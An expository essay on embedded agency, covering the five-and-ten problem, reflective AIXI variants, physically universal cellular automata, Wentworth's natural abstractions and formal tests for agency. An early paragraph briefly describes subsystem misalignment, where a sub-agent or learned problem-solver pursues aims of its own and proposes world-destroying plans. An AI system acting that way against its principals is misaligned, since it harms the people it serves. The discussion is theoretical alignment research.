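Research on embedded world-models is about how an agent should reason when all its hypotheses are false. Keeping several models of the same world at different levels of detail may be part of the answer, but nobody has a general theory of how to move between them. An agent that improves its model may also discover that its goal refers to something the new model doesn't contain. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed for cases in which the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. A hypothesis in this theory can describe only some features of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case in everything else.

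Robust delegation is about agents that hand over their goals to a more capable successor, which could be an improved version of themselves. The original agent decides what to build, but the successor is much more intelligent and may have to interpret instructions from a confused and easily manipulated predecessor. Results in logic also make it difficult for an agent to prove that it can trust a reasoner stronger than itself. AIXI avoids these problems because it never changes and already has unlimited computing power.

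Subsystem alignment concerns conflicts inside an agent. Suppose an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to raise money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look like ways to make money but would destroy the world. An agent can also create such a conflict by accident, because a search through many possible problem-solvers may find one that solves the problem but has aims of its own.

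The remaining area, decision theory, contains the simplest and strangest failure.

### Five dollars or ten

Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all she cares about is how much money she gets. Suppose she also knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To calculate the expected utility of taking the five, she needs the probability of each outcome given that she takes it. That probability is

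P(outcome given five) = P(outcome and five) / P(five) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Her self-knowledge has made it impossible to evaluate the alternative.

Using logic instead of probabilities gives a worse result. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own source code and the code of its very simple universe, which pays out whichever amount the program takes, five or ten. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and the ten if it finds no such proof in the time available.

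One would expect the agent to take the ten. The complication comes from the statement S, "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program doesn't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.
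4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this much about itself by reading its own code.
5. According to Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself.
6. There is therefore a proof of S. The program finds it and takes the five.

The reasoning is circular but valid. The program takes the five because it has proved that the ten is worthless, and the proof works only because the program takes the five. More thinking time hurts, since a program that gave up early would have taken the ten. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that tries short proofs first and acts on whatever it learns. It takes the ten here because it is easy to prove that the ten pays 10, but in a more complicated universe the misleading proof may be shorter.

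AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its actions are inputs. It can feed "five" and "ten" into every program on its list and compare the rewards. An embedded agent can evaluate an action it won't take only if it can somehow imagine taking it, and no one has a fully satisfactory account of how an agent that can predict itself would do this. This casts doubt on the suggestion that an agent's options are simply the actions it evaluates. People still choose the ten without difficulty, perhaps because they are never certain what they will do until they have done it.

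### Agents that model themselves

Several variants of AIXI use this kind of uncertainty. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, which doesn't know its own policy and learns to predict it by observing its actions. It looks only one step ahead and relies on its self-predictions after that. Its behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One of them is that its actual policy is among those it considers, but the paper doesn't establish this.

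A reflective oracle supplies what is missing. It answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle, which could lead to a contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half, and in this case the random answer is what makes the probability exactly one half. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used such an oracle to define a reflective AIXI, whose list of worlds includes worlds containing other agents of its own kind.

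Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can approximate them by revising its answers until they settle, although nobody can generally tell when an answer is final. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what we could learn from it about self-improving agents.

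They also tested the most direct way to embed AIXI, which is to stop treating actions as inputs and instead predict actions and observations together as a single sequence. They call this joint AIXI. In one environment, each observation repeats the agent's last action. A person would notice this within a few steps, but Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to an unbroken run of these repetitions falls towards zero.

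These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof treats them as chosen by an adversary. Joint AIXI might never produce one itself, so the theorem shows that a guarantee is missing without showing that the agent would behave badly in practice. A small change that makes the model's probabilities add up to one allows it to learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

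Meulemans and colleagues go further by giving their agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. They prove that a suitable predictor exists for a list that includes all computable universes as well as universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Every action must also have a nonzero probability, so the calculation that gave Emmy 0/0 is always defined.

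An agent of this kind treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. AIXI-like agents that treat their actions as interventions from outside would defect even against an exact copy. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe can infer that its copy will make the same choice it does, and can therefore cooperate. It favours simple universes, which encourages such inferences because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

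The same habit can go wrong if an agent believes that departing from its usual behaviour would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. The agent then never departs from that behaviour, so it never finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. The failure resembles the five-and-ten problem, with probabilities in place of proofs. An agent convinced that the ten is worthless always takes the five, even though every quantity in its calculation is well defined.

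Their agents are still uncomputable, and they must all share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version to lose its grain of truth, and don't know whether it would then perform slightly worse or much worse. How such an agent could safely modify itself is also an open question. Although these agents include themselves in their models, their universes still consist of alternating actions and observations, and the theory doesn't derive these channels between agent and world from anything more basic.

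### Whether real agents approach AIXI

In Norton's terms, AIXI is an idealisation, but one can also use its formula as an approximate guide to what a capable agent will do. Whether the guide gets more accurate as agents become more capable depends on where they are.

AIXI is a limit that a program in Alexei's position can approach by considering more worlds and running each for longer. For any fixed tolerance, some such procedure eventually settles on actions within that tolerance of the best, though nobody can compute when it has settled. A chess computer is in nearly the same position, because the game doesn't depend on the computer's wiring and nothing on the board can damage it.

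Even in this favourable case, the limit lacks an important property of the agents that approach it. Every bounded version of AIXI is a program, so AIXI can include it in the worlds it considers, but AIXI isn't a program and can't include itself. Norton's infinite cylinder differed from the stretched ellipsoids in a similar way.

More computing power doesn't remove the differences between embedded agents and AIXI. When Emmy gets a bigger memory, the world that contains her gets bigger too, and she still can't store all of it. If other agents improve at the same rate, they may not become easier to predict. Greater intelligence would probably help her avoid anvils, but she could still be destroyed. The program in the five-and-ten problem makes a worse choice when it has more computing time.

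AIXI's failures differ in kind. A shortage of memory or time causes errors that may be small enough for an approximation to tolerate. The five-and-ten problem arises because the idealisation assumes the agent can treat its own action as an input, whereas an embedded agent has to construct a way to do this. AIXI should be a good guide where the surroundings can't easily alter the agent and contain nothing that predicts or copies it. A robot vacuum cleaner mostly meets these conditions, but a widely used AI model doesn't if it deals with copies of itself and its developers retrain it.

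### A world where the boundary can move

Another approach is to start from the physics and look for a world in which agent and environment have the same status. In *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, Janzing (2010) considers an experiment in which a computer fires laser pulses at a few trapped ions. The computer, laser and ions are all parts of one physical system, although we normally say that the computer and laser control the ions. Even the laser's presence is just one possible state of the region of space it occupies. Janzing asks whether simple laws exist under which any region can control any other.

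His candidates were cellular automata, which are grid worlds like the Game of Life. He calls a cellular automaton physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the cells outside will carry out that transformation when the automaton runs under its own laws. For example, some arrangement must rotate the contents of a five-by-five square by 90 degrees, whatever those contents are.

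The Game of Life fails this test, although one can build a computer in it. Aaronson's blog post *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* gives the example of a single live cell deep inside an otherwise empty square. The cell disappears in one step without a trace, so no machinery outside the square could ever detect that it was there. Reversible laws don't lose information this way, but some allow impenetrable walls, and nothing outside a box sealed with them can affect its contents.

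Schaeffer (2014), in a paper also called *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, constructed the first physically universal automaton. Particles move diagonally across a grid and interact only when exactly three of them meet in a two-by-two block. Any finite group of particles eventually separates into four clouds that fly apart. An outside machine transforms a square by catching the clouds as they leave, computing what the square contained and what the result should be, and sending in particles that collide to produce that result. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015) gave a one-dimensional version, and Schaeffer's *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton* (2015) gave a quantum one.

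In such a world, the machine that transforms the square is also a pattern of cells, which a larger machine around it could have prepared. As *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2017) explains, one can therefore shift the boundary between controller and controlled arbitrarily. In AIXI, by contrast, the boundary is part of the definition. Some boundaries are still more useful than others. A boundary through the middle of the machine is physically legitimate, but it would make the machine's behaviour much harder to summarise.

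These worlds also rule out AIXI's immunity to damage. Janzing proved that no finite arrangement of cells can keep a region in a chosen state forever. Such an arrangement would have to work whatever the distant cells contained, but physical universality implies that some arrangement of the distant cells would swap the region's contents with whatever a faraway patch held. So no finite agent in such a world can guarantee that its policy will last, because some state of its surroundings would overwrite it.

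Janzing also suggests replacing the weights that AIXI gives to programs. Those weights depend only on a program's length, not on how hard it would be to keep the program running undisturbed. He would instead start an automaton with one half random and the other half empty, like a hot region beside a cold one, and see which patterns tend to form. Patterns that need careful isolation would then be less probable, even if they had short descriptions.

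Control in these automata requires great precision. Aaronson says that Schaeffer's construction is wildly sensitive to the smallest amount of noise. *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface* (Janzing, 2018) shows that some precision is unavoidable. Suppose we specify only the density of particles in each of several large regions of the controller, and want every controller with those densities to flip one particular cell and leave its right-hand neighbour alone. If we shift the whole controller one cell to the right, the densities hardly change, so it should still flip the original cell. But the laws are the same everywhere, so the shifted controller must flip the neighbour instead. Therefore, no set of densities can guarantee the result.

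A coarse-grained description of a controller may thus leave out something that determines what it does. Specifying the target's position relative to the controller might remove the difficulty, but Janzing points out that a large device has no obvious position down to the scale of a single cell. People can move individual atoms with hand-operated microscopes, although they cannot hold their hands nearly that steady. He leaves open how clumsy movements can produce such precise effects.

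## When an agent can be summarised and when its inner details matter

Janzing's controllers need more precision than a coarse description supplies, but most machines don't, which is why programmers can ignore transistors. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, believes that understanding when such details can be ignored would solve most of the problem of understanding agents. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he conjectures that the four groups of problems that Emmy faces and Alexei doesn't are mostly problems of abstraction, which means describing a system coarsely while still answering some class of questions reliably.

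Emmy's world-model must leave things out but still be right about actions she won't take, such as picking the five-dollar bill. It must also let her find other agents in a description of the world that may not mention agents. Wentworth offers all this as an intuition, not a proof, and allows for exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its code to run faster without changing its outputs.

### What matters from far away

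Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) proposes keeping only the information that is relevant to distant things. An astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat every other star as a point with a mass, a position and a momentum, and ignore its churning plasma. The summary has to satisfy

P(distant events | full detail of the star) = P(distant events | summary of the star).

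Planning requires more, because a planner intends to change things. All the ways of producing a given summary must have the same distant effects. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the last part of the trip before the first, as long as every route they are considering reaches the highway by noon.

Gravity shows how quickly such a summary improves with distance. Suppose a body consists of two equal masses, each a distance R from its centre, and we measure its gravitational potential (which determines how much energy it takes to escape) at a distance d along the line through them. If M is the total mass and G is the gravitational constant, a single point at the centre would give a potential of −GM/d. The true value is

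−(GM/2) × [1/(d − R) + 1/(d + R)] = −(GM/d) × [1 + (R/d)² + (R/d)⁴ + …].

The terms in R/d cancel because the point is at the centre of mass. The leading correction is therefore (R/d)².

| Distance from the centre | Estimated correction, (R/d)² | Actual correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 radii | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 radii | 1% | 1.01% |
| 2 radii | 25% | 33% |
| 1.1 radii | 83% | 476% |

Other shapes have larger or smaller corrections, and a perfect sphere has none. The nearest star to the Sun is about 58 million solar radii away, so (R/d)² is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The point-mass description gets gradually less accurate as two stars approach each other. It becomes useless if they come close enough for tides to tear them apart, because there are then no longer two bodies to summarise.

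In the comments on a later post, *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), Wentworth describes a test for whether an abstraction is valid. We work out one star's summary from its details, use that to predict a second star's summary, and use the second summary to update our beliefs about the second star's details. This should give the same result as reasoning directly from one star's details to the other's. The abstraction would fail if flares on one star helped to predict flares on the other even after we had taken the summaries into account, but a coincidental match between two flares wouldn't matter.

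### What distance means for an agent

In an interview with AXRP, Wentworth describes an agent as an abstraction and its boundary as the boundary of that abstraction. He defines distance using Markov blankets, layers of variables through which everything inside must act on everything outside. Something is far from an agent's inner workings if their influence on it must pass through many layers. By this standard, someone sitting across the table from you is far from your neurons, because most of what that person learns about them comes through what you say and do. An engineer on another continent can be close to a robot's circuits if they can read its memory.

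Noise makes the layers effective by removing most information as it passes through them. If people pass a yes-or-no message down a line and each person mishears it 10% of the time, a listener has about 0.53 bits of information about the original message after one step and about 0.008 bits after ten. More generally, by Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, only information that each step preserves almost perfectly remains relevant over long distances. Digital circuits preserve information by tolerating small errors, for example by treating both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a logical zero.

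The parts of an agent model then have a physical interpretation. Actions summarise what the rest of the world can detect of the agent, and observations summarise what the agent can detect of the rest of the world. However, the summary may depend on where the observer is. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, imagined a house with two antennas pointing in different directions, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other broadcasting the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that different information would be available in each direction. Similarly, a doctor and an employer may need different summaries of the same person.

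### When inner details get out

A surgeon operating on a brain works so closely with an agent that its inner details matter. Two people might have the same beliefs and goals but store a particular memory in different places, so the same cut would affect them differently. Their surgeons would need the details that the agent model leaves out. A commenter on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raised a similar problem in computers, called row hammer, as a puzzle for the theory. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and change the data there. A programmer who thinks of memory as a list of numbers has no reason to expect this, because the list leaves out the physical layout of the cells.

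An agent's inner details can also affect its outcome through a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by Nozick in 1969, an agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take only the closed box or both. A predictor has already examined the agent, perhaps by reading its source code, and put the $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

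The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes seems to yield an extra $1,000. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and those that take both receive $11,000. Taking only the closed box has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but both sides can accept that information about the agent reached the box without passing through its action. This is impossible in a model where actions are the agent's only influence on the world.

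How much detail we need to add depends on the predictor. If it responds only to what the program would choose, we can still summarise the program by its policy, as long as we allow the policy to affect events before the action. But another predictor might put the million in the box only if the program was also shorter than a thousand lines. Two programs with the same goal and policy could then receive different amounts, and we couldn't explain the difference using only observations, policy and goal.

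World-models can also influence what they describe. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of a traffic map that recommends the emptiest road, which then fills up as drivers follow the recommendation. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either road A, which takes 20 minutes when empty, or road B, which takes 25, and every hundred drivers on a road add one minute to the trip. If the map sends everyone to A, that road takes 30 minutes while B would take 25. If it randomly sends 75% of drivers to A and the rest to B, both roads take 27.5 minutes and nobody gains by ignoring the advice.

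Wentworth hopes that a theory of ordinary maps will suggest the right rules for maps that affect their own accuracy. Demski doubts, in a comment, that the extension will be that simple. The randomness in the traffic advice exists only to stop the prediction from defeating itself, so it has a different source from uncertainty about the weather. Demski suggests that these may be fundamentally different kinds of probability, even though reflective oracles treat them alike.

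### Two copies of one program

Suppose two copies of the same program are running, the result depends on what both of them do, and both know this. Functional decision theory holds that each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how agents ought to choose:

1. To call a piece of running code an agent is to replace its loops, conditions and arithmetic with a short statement: its output maximises a certain objective, given its input.
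2. This summary is valid only if the details it omits are independent of the details of other things in the model, once we know the summaries of those things. The plasmas of distant stars meet this condition.
3. The omitted details include the structure of the calculation. Both copies have the same structure, so learning how one of them works tells us how the other works too.
4. If we treat only one copy as an agent, omitted details on one side of the agent boundary therefore match details on the other. The summary fails.
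5. If we put both copies and their source code inside a single boundary, the match is entirely internal. The agent description can then be valid, provided the combined system really does maximise something.

The choice of boundary between agent and environment explains why AIXI-like agents defect against exact copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a copy that defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If we treat one copy as the agent and the other as its environment, defecting is better whatever the other copy does. If we treat both copies as one agent, they can only cooperate together or defect together, so cooperating is better because each copy gets 3 instead of 1.

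Copies are not always perfect, so suppose the two programs make the same choice with probability q. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The recommended action switches at this threshold even if the match between the programs weakens gradually, so a small error in the description can reverse a decision that depends on it.

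Wentworth points out "glaring holes" in the argument. The main one is that it isn't clear why the failure in step 4 matters, since the result depends on what the copies do, not on how they calculate it. One possible answer is that an agent doesn't know in advance what it will do, so it can learn something useful about the copies' joint behaviour from knowing that the other copy has the same inner structure. Wentworth wasn't satisfied with this answer and found the gap "honestly kind of embarrassing".

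The omitted details matter in some games. Suppose two copies of a program each press a red or blue button, and each wins a dollar if they press the same one. Knowing only that each copy maximises its winnings, we can't tell which button it will press. If we treat the copies as independent and give each button a probability of one half, we predict that they win half the time, but identical programs with identical inputs would always win. We could fix this by adding the preferred colour to the summary, but that brings back the objection that behaviour is all we need.

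The argument also doesn't cover two programs that behave alike but were written separately, since they may share no inner structure. Here Wentworth defers to Demski's view that decision theory should deal with behaviour that matches for a reason, not by coincidence. Copies could also become more independent by randomising, and each could then be a separate agent, at least with respect to the randomised choices.

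Even if the argument is incomplete, it usefully replaces "Is this decision optimal?" with "Is it valid to describe this system as an agent that maximises this objective?" Answering the second question requires saying where the description is valid. For Wentworth, that would include both the conditions under which it applies and the kinds of question it can answer. A description of one copy might reliably predict how it plays chess against a stranger but fail when it plays against its twin.

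### What the mathematics guarantees

Since 2020, Wentworth and others have tried to work out which summaries different observers would share. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a gear. We can learn its rotation speed from any small patch of the metal and use that speed to predict the motion of any other patch. The post outlines a proof that looking for such repeated information is equivalent to looking for information that matters at a distance.

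Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem that allows for error. A latent variable is one that an observer infers instead of observing directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world. A variable L is a natural latent for them if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know L, learning about X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
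- Redundancy: we can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant one.

Suppose another observer explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a different variable, B. B must contain everything the two parts have in common, or it wouldn't fully explain the connection. Either part reveals L, so L is something they have in common, and B therefore determines L, however strange the second observer's concepts are. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second observer could choose X₁ itself as B, so a variable that we can recover from every possible B must be recoverable from X₁ alone, and by the same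 argument from X₂ alone.

A coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 illustrates the error bound. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The two majorities nearly always match, so if she knows one batch, her average uncertainty about the majority in the other is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias will have at most twice that uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

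The guarantee holds only if the observers already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree to divide the world into those parts. If they agree only about how a thermostat behaves in ordinary rooms, the theorem doesn't cover the candle case.

It is also unclear whether a goal is a natural latent. For someone's goal to be the natural latent that connects their behaviour on Monday and Tuesday, each day's behaviour would have to reveal the goal by itself, and nothing else could connect the two days. But people also carry over memories, habits and unfinished tasks. The goal might be one part of a larger summary, though Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to goals.

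Sam Eisenstat's theory is better suited to summaries with several parts. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it using clerks at an information desk who must fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. The aim is to minimise the total text they fetch. For example, an answer about fluids might need 30 pages of its own and an answer about animal populations 20, while both rely on the same 50 pages about differential equations.

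| How the pages are organised | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large notebook | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two self-contained notebooks | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Three notebooks, one of them shared | 80 | 70 | 100 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others for any set of questions, so it doesn't matter which questions visitors ask most often. Eisenstat proved that when two people organise the same information nearly this well, each person's parts can be approximately translated into the other's. As with natural latents, the two people have to share a starting point, here a list of questions.

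Neither theorem describes how to find a good summary in raw data. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) makes some progress by recovering a high-level causal model from low-level measurements alone. Many earlier methods needed data from both levels or a high-level variable chosen in advance. The new method assumes that a few hidden factors carry the influences between low-level variables, and that certain measurements can serve as anchors for identifying those factors. An agent's goals and beliefs may not meet these assumptions.

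Wentworth's progress report at the end of 2025, *The Plan*, described natural latents as a foothold and listed what was still missing. The theory can help identify which variables belong in a high-level description, but it provides little guidance on the laws that connect them or the best way to represent them. It also can't efficiently generate realistic low-level details from a summary. Even if we could show that observations, beliefs and goals were the right variables for describing an agent, we would still need to derive the rule that turns them into actions. A survey of AI safety research, *Natural abstractions*, estimates that the equivalent of between one and ten full-time researchers work in this field.

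### Whether observers would choose the same summaries

These theorems are most useful if different observers tend to arrive at the same summaries. *The Plan* argues that they will, using the example of a gas. Uncertainty about the molecules grows with every collision, so after a short time an observer can predict only what follows from the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth holds that this limit applies equally to humans, aliens and superintelligences, because it is a fact about the gas.

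In ordinary air, a collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's path by roughly a hundred, and each molecule collides about seven billion times a second. In a classical model, an initial error of 10⁻³⁰ metres would grow to the width of an atom after about ten collisions, in less than two nanoseconds. So someone who cares only about one molecule's position gains nothing by ignoring the usual variables, because after a moment nothing else they could realistically measure would help predict it.

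Critics object that this argument takes the observer's instruments for granted. The entropy of a gas depends on how finely its possible states are divided into macrostates, and the motion of the molecules doesn't determine that division. An observer with different senses starts with different information and might summarise it differently. Wentworth's supporters can reply that intelligent observers aren't limited to their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it. As observers acquire more instruments, the differences in what they can detect should shrink, although how far they shrink is an empirical question.

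In some systems, information that seems lost is still recoverable. When a radio pulse sets the atomic nuclei in a sample spinning in step, they soon drift out of step and their combined magnetic signal disappears. A second pulse can bring them back into step and restore the signal. An observer who recorded only the signal's strength could not predict its return. The molecules in a gas are too chaotic for this kind of reversal to work in practice, so the argument from chaos supports convergence on temperature much more strongly than convergence on summaries in general.

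A different objection is that one physical theory often doesn't turn smoothly into another. Ray optics should be the limit of wave optics as the wavelength of light approaches zero. But ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool. In wave optics, the brightness there is finite, but it increases about tenfold each time the wavelength becomes a thousand times smaller, so it grows without bound as the wavelength approaches zero. Physicists call this kind of limit singular, and some philosophers conclude that physics is a patchwork of descriptions, each suited to its own scale, with no single natural description for observers to converge on.

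Singular limits are a good reason not to expect one set of summaries to work at every scale, but a weaker reason to expect observers to disagree about any particular scale. The ray description of light fails at the same bright lines for every observer, and works for all of them a short distance away. The theorem about natural latents also needs only a bounded error in the case at hand, not a smooth limit.

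Babies and neural networks provide some evidence that the world has natural divisions, but it is hard to interpret. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and everything else, yet a baby can learn the word "apple" from an example or two. Wentworth argued in the AXRP interview that babies must already have a strong sense of which categories are worth naming. Wentworth and Lorell add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and that researchers can sometimes merge separately trained networks successfully. But babies have similar brains, and most networks learn from photographs and text that humans produced, so their agreement might reflect these similarities more than any natural divisions in the world.

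A commenter on *The Plan* suggested that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI system might not find them natural even if it agreed with us about gases. Agency could turn out to be like gases or like humour. Wentworth told AXRP that it belongs with clean mathematical concepts such as information, and that researchers haven't found the right language for it yet. Energy, particle number and volume summarise a gas because collisions destroy all other information about it. No comparable argument shows that beliefs and goals are what survives of the activity in a brain, so the argument about gases doesn't establish Wentworth's view.

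## Formal definitions of an agent and what each must assume

Several researchers have tried to define agency mathematically. A successful definition would make it easier to accept Wentworth's view that agency is a clean mathematical concept. Their definitions are exact enough for us to apply them all to the same object, a simplified version of McCarthy's thermostat that reads either "cold" or "warm" every minute and then turns the heater on or off. It could follow any of four rules: always on, always off, on only when it is cold, or on only when it is warm. A working thermostat follows the third rule.

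### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Watching the firm and the rock under existing conditions doesn't reveal this difference, so an experimenter has to change those conditions and see whether the behaviour changes too.

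Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change chooses left.

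An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which represents the rule that produces the variable from its causes. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that it is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Their test for agents uses arrows between these mechanisms:

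1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow to any mechanism that responds.
2. Repeat the change with the first variable cut off from everything it affects. If the response persists, the variable matters for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
3. Repeat it with the responding variable cut off from everything it affects. If the response stops, that variable was adapting because of its consequences.
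4. An arrow that passes both checks runs from a goal to a decision.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy passes. The arrow from the ice fails at step 2, because the mouse ignores the ice once the ice's position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

Suppose somebody alters the heater to cool the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat's policy hasn't adapted, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished program usually has a fixed policy, but the training process would have produced a different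 one in a different environment. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

### Which variables are mechanisms

This test requires someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the mouse's situation with or without mechanism nodes. The test finds an agent in only one of these drawings, although both represent essentially the same causal model.

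Kenton and colleagues offer a partial solution for situations that repeat. In their example, a program repeatedly chooses among slot machines, basing its choice on the payouts from earlier rounds. If we leave the earlier rounds out of the graph, their influence becomes an arrow from the machines' payout rule to the program's policy. The mechanisms are then whatever stays fixed within a round but can influence later rounds.

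For the thermostat, each minute can be one round of the repeated game. A week of records with the altered heater would show no change in the thermostat's policy. But over a winter, the owner would probably get cold enough to call an engineer, who would rewire the thermostat. The repeated game supplies the mechanisms, but we still have to decide how long to watch and whether the owner and engineer are part of the system.

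We also have to decide which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables for a thermometer, namely the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the test identifies the blueprint as a decision and correctness as its goal. If we omit only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we omit only correctness, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each answer is reasonable, since designers choose blueprints to get certain thermometers, and they want those thermometers in order to get correct readings.

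The number of agents the test finds can depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning systems contain an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model of such a system, the test finds two agents. The actor's goal is to pick the actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates. In a coarser model, the test finds one agent whose goal is to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

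The procedure provably finds exactly the right decisions and goals under five conditions, one of which is that every agent responds to every change with the policy that maximises its expected utility. The proof starts from a system that already contains decisions and goals, so it shows that the procedure can recover ideal agents, not that every physical system has a correct division into agents and other things. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also report some that aren't there. It also wrongly counts a person and a robot assistant as one agent when they share a goal.

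### Comparing goals with mechanical rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use only what a system actually does. They turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation with two lists of explanations. One list contains devices, which are rules that map inputs to outputs. The other contains agents, each of which has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. Let M_device be the average probability that the devices on the list assign to the observed outputs, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, and let M_agent be the same for the agents. If the two kinds of explanation were equally likely to begin with, then

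P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The calculation favoured "device" by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and "agent" by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Assuming that agents keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of "device". When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to one in favour of "agent".

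Like Dennett, they regard a thermostat as a borderline case, since its goal is about as simple to state as its rule. Their formulas show how easily it can be classed as either a device or an agent. Suppose the thermostat has responded correctly to ten cold readings and ten warm ones. A device has a separate unknown probability of turning the heater on for each kind of reading. If every value was equally likely beforehand, the chance of ten correct responses is 1/11 for each kind, or 1/121 for both. An agent has a single unknown probability of choosing the best action, so with the right goal its chance of being correct all 20 times is 1/21. If we consider several possible target temperatures and only one fits, we must divide 1/21 by the number of targets.

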